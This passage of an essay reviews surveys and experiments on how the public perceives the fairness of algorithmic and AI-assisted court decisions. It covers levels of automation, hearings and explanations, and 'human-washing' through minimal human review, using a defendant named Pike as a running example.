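About 40% of respondents chose the intermediate level of automation for gathering information, compared with 17 to 21% for the other stages, where low automation was the most common choice. If the levels are numbered from 1 to 5, the average was 2.9 for gathering information and about half a point lower for each later stage. The three later stages did not differ significantly from one another, so respondents apparently did not distinguish between analysing a case and deciding it.

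Barysė and Sarel had thought people might trust software more with analysis, which seems more technical. They suggest that respondents were used to search engines. People may also suspect that judges make up their minds early and then look only for material that supports their view, in which case a program might search more fairly. The survey had no question about reasons, so it can't show whether either explanation is right.

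### What "low automation" meant

Respondents were less cautious than the labels suggest. Low automation, the second level on the list, means a keyword search at the first stage, but at the last stage it means a program that writes the whole ruling, with an outcome and reasons, which the judge may sign unchanged. Learned Hand's program does something close to this for judges in Los Angeles. Only 18% of respondents wanted the judge alone to write the ruling, and 81% chose an option in which a program drafts it. The half-point drop in the level they chose therefore does not show that people wanted less powerful software at the end of a case.

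Respondents may also have understood the option of a text "with a final solution and reasoning" in different ways, because the questionnaire does not specify whether the judge has already chosen the solution. A respondent who imagined a program typing up the judge's own decision accepted a much smaller role for the program than one who imagined it proposing 18 months for Pike.

Barysė and Sarel conclude that judges who want to keep public support might use technology more freely early in a case and avoid it later. Pike's case is a reason to be careful with this advice, since the false conviction and the missing letter both came from the gathering stage. The most popular option for that stage, a program that only highlights while the judge selects, would have protected him fairly well. But 27% preferred a program that selects, and with that program the letter might never have reached the judge.

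Legal professionals differed from other respondents only at the last stage. Between gathering information and carrying out the decision, the preferred level of automation fell by 0.47 points among other respondents and by 0.29 points more among legal professionals. Perhaps lawyers know from experience how much a judge's wording of a ruling matters. Or they may want to protect their income, if they think clients pay them to influence what the judge writes. The finding is uncertain because the sample included only 53 legal professionals and the 0.29-point estimate, with a standard error of 0.15, is borderline statistically significant. The paper's text also reports a much smaller p-value than its table does.

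The survey also used a convenience sample, which may not represent Lithuanians in general. More than half of the respondents had been to court in some role, but only two as judges and four as criminal defendants, so we can learn almost nothing from the survey about how people in Pike's position see these tools. The questions were about "most cases", not sentencing, where a mistake can mean years in prison. The programs were hypothetical, and in 2021 few respondents can have seen software write a convincing legal argument. Respondents who knew more about legal technology, or trusted it more, tended to choose more automation, so familiarity with language models might have led people to accept more of it, though learning that these models invent precedents might have made them more wary.

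### Human and algorithmic judges compared

Other researchers have run randomised experiments in which each participant reads about a human or an algorithmic decision-maker and rates it.

*Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* (Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues, 2022) reports two such experiments, with 1,822 participants in total. People recognised that an algorithmic judge would be cheaper and faster, but they trusted a human judge more and were more willing to take a case to one. In the second experiment, trust was 0.53 standard deviations higher for the human judge, and willingness was 1.04 higher. If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, and we randomly pair participants who read about the human judge with participants who read about the algorithm, the first would report more trust in about 65% of pairs and more willingness in about 77%. The difference in willingness matters for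 someone who can choose whether to sue, but Pike had no choice about going to court, so the smaller difference in trust is more relevant to sentencing.

A judge who uses software falls somewhere between these two extremes. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, described several degrees of human involvement to 1,598 Americans whom they recruited on an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read about police searches, school admissions and the placement of refugees, with the same division of labour in all three. They rated fairness and accuracy from 1 to 7 without learning how any case turned out:

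| Who decides | Fairness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A human who sees the algorithm's assessment and always makes their own | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| A human without an algorithm | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| A human who usually relies on the algorithm alone | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| The algorithm, which no human can override | 4.64 | 4.83 |

The algorithm alone scored lowest, but it was only a quarter of a point below the human alone and still above the middle of the scale. The second and third rows do not differ significantly in fairness, so people apparently saw little difference between an official who did all the work and one who usually left it to a program. None of the three scenarios was a court case, and a decision about a school place is a weaker test of what people will tolerate than a decision about a prison sentence.

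### A hearing before an algorithm

People might dislike algorithmic judges because they cannot listen, or because nobody can follow their reasoning. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested whether fixing these two faults would make people see an algorithm as fairer. In September 2020 they gave 1,710 Americans a story about a man who wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, asked for bail on a marijuana charge, or awaited sentencing for manslaughter after a bank teller died of a heart attack during his robbery. He lost in every version, and in the sentencing version he got the maximum of 15 years.

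The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John got a hearing, and whether anyone could understand the decision. At the algorithm's hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions. Understandable decisions followed a flowchart that John could rerun with different facts to see what would change.

On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's. A hearing raised ratings by about 0.30 points and an understandable decision by about 0.31. The gap between algorithm and human was about 0.35 points for the refund and 0.56 for the sentence, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Chen and colleagues take the similarity as a sign that people do not especially distrust machines in serious cases. However, the estimate of the difference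 is so imprecise that the gap could also be much wider at sentencing.

In March 2021 they repeated the bail story with 5,086 people. The gap was now 0.58 points, a hearing added 0.29 and an understandable decision added 0.30. An algorithm that offers both therefore comes out level with a human who offers neither:

$$-0.578+0.287+0.295\approx0$$

The hearing and the explanation made human and algorithmic decisions seem fairer by about the same amount, so they did not noticeably narrow the gap between the two when both followed the same procedure. Chen and colleagues call the first result "algorithmic offsetting" and see a use for it where human procedures are poor. An agency that now decides claims on paper and answers with a form letter might seem no less fair if it switched to an algorithm and gave people a hearing and an explanation. There is less room for this in sentencing, where Pike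 already had a hearing at which his lawyer could speak and a judge who gave reasons, however thin. An algorithm with the same procedure would probably still seem less fair than the judge.

The researchers also asked participants how accurate and thorough the decision-maker was, whether it understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel he had a chance to speak. They estimate that beliefs about accuracy account for 29% of the gap, thoroughness for 27%, understanding for 12%, and the chance to speak for only 2%. They infer that people might accept algorithmic judges once the programs prove more accurate. The estimates depend on strong assumptions that, as the researchers acknowledge, nobody can verify. The result is also hard to reconcile with Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's finding that the lower fairness rating of the algorithm on its own hardly changed after accounting for accuracy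 ratings.

Even if accuracy explains part of the gap, it is hard to see what would persuade people that an algorithm sentences accurately, because no later outcome proves a sentence right.

### How little human review is enough

The most recent study, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (2026), is by Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, who include researchers from each of the previous two studies. Participants rated the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision. Across two experiments with 7,651 people, participants again rated the algorithm alone as less fair than the human. The gap disappeared when a human reviewed the recommendation, even minimally.

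A 2025 abstract from the Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics (ACLE) describes an earlier version with more than 4,800 observations. Some participants read about a judge who reviewed the case thoroughly and others about one who reviewed it briefly, with or without an algorithm. The brief review was enough to close the gap completely.

The 2022 study by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach is partly consistent with this. Its participants considered an official who usually relied on the algorithm about as fair as one who worked without it, but they rated an official who analysed every case clearly higher. Perhaps people notice whether a human looks at each case but not how closely. The difference might equally come from the settings, because participants may assume that a judge is careful but not that a police officer is.

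In the 2026 experiments, human review closed the gap completely for white participants and for conservative participants, but only partly for Black liberals. A court that relied on the average result could conclude that nobody minds, even though doubts remained among people who, as the Kentucky results suggest, have reason to question how judges use these tools.

Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate. This fits Ben Green's argument about promises of oversight, and the experiments suggest why such promises reassure the public. The Los Angeles court can truthfully say that a judge reviews and edits every draft. Most people would probably be satisfied, but they could not tell whether she had spent an hour or a minute on a draft.

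### Perceived fairness and due process

Courts have practical reasons to care about these ratings. Both groups of experimenters draw on research in legal psychology that suggests people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair. If Pike had thought a machine had put him on probation, he might have been less willing to keep to the conditions. Courts also act in the public's name, so they have reason to respect public opinion even where obedience is not at risk. However, the experiments measured opinions about invented cases and did not test whether anyone became less law-abiding.

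Due process protects the defendant, and public approval cannot replace it. Suppose a program recommends 18 months for Pike because of the dismissed charge. The judge looks at the recommendation for a minute and signs, and neither she nor Pike's lawyer can see what it was based on. The 2026 experiments suggest that many people would find this as fair as a sentence from a judge working alone. Yet Pike has had no chance to answer the information against him, which was also the fault in *Gardner*.

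People can also distrust a procedure that treats someone well. In one version of the camera story, John explains his complaint at a hearing, the algorithm decides whether the lens has a smudge, and he can follow each step of its reasoning and check what would have changed the result. Many human arbitrators offer less. But participants rated algorithms lower in the refund story too, and the experiments provide no evidence that a hearing and an explanation close that gap when a human arbitrator also offers them. The distrust is understandable, since real software may not work as the story describes, but it doesn't show that John got an unfair decision.

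In a feature on robot judges, The Nation (2026) attacks the slogan of China's "smart courts", which promises to make people "feel fairness and justice". It objects that such programs compute without deliberating and cannot reproduce the feeling of having someone listen to your argument. This is doubtful as a claim about feelings, because participants did rate an algorithm as fairer when it gave John a hearing. The objection is stronger as a claim about the hearing itself, because John has not had a fair hearing if nothing he says can affect the result, even if he feels satisfied afterwards.

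Public opinion would be a better guide if people knew more about the procedure they were rating. Researchers could give all participants the same description of Pike's sentencing, then tell half of them that the judge spent one minute on the recommendation and that Pike's lawyer never saw the points behind it. If ratings fell sharply in that half, people's approval of brief human review would depend on their not knowing how brief it was.
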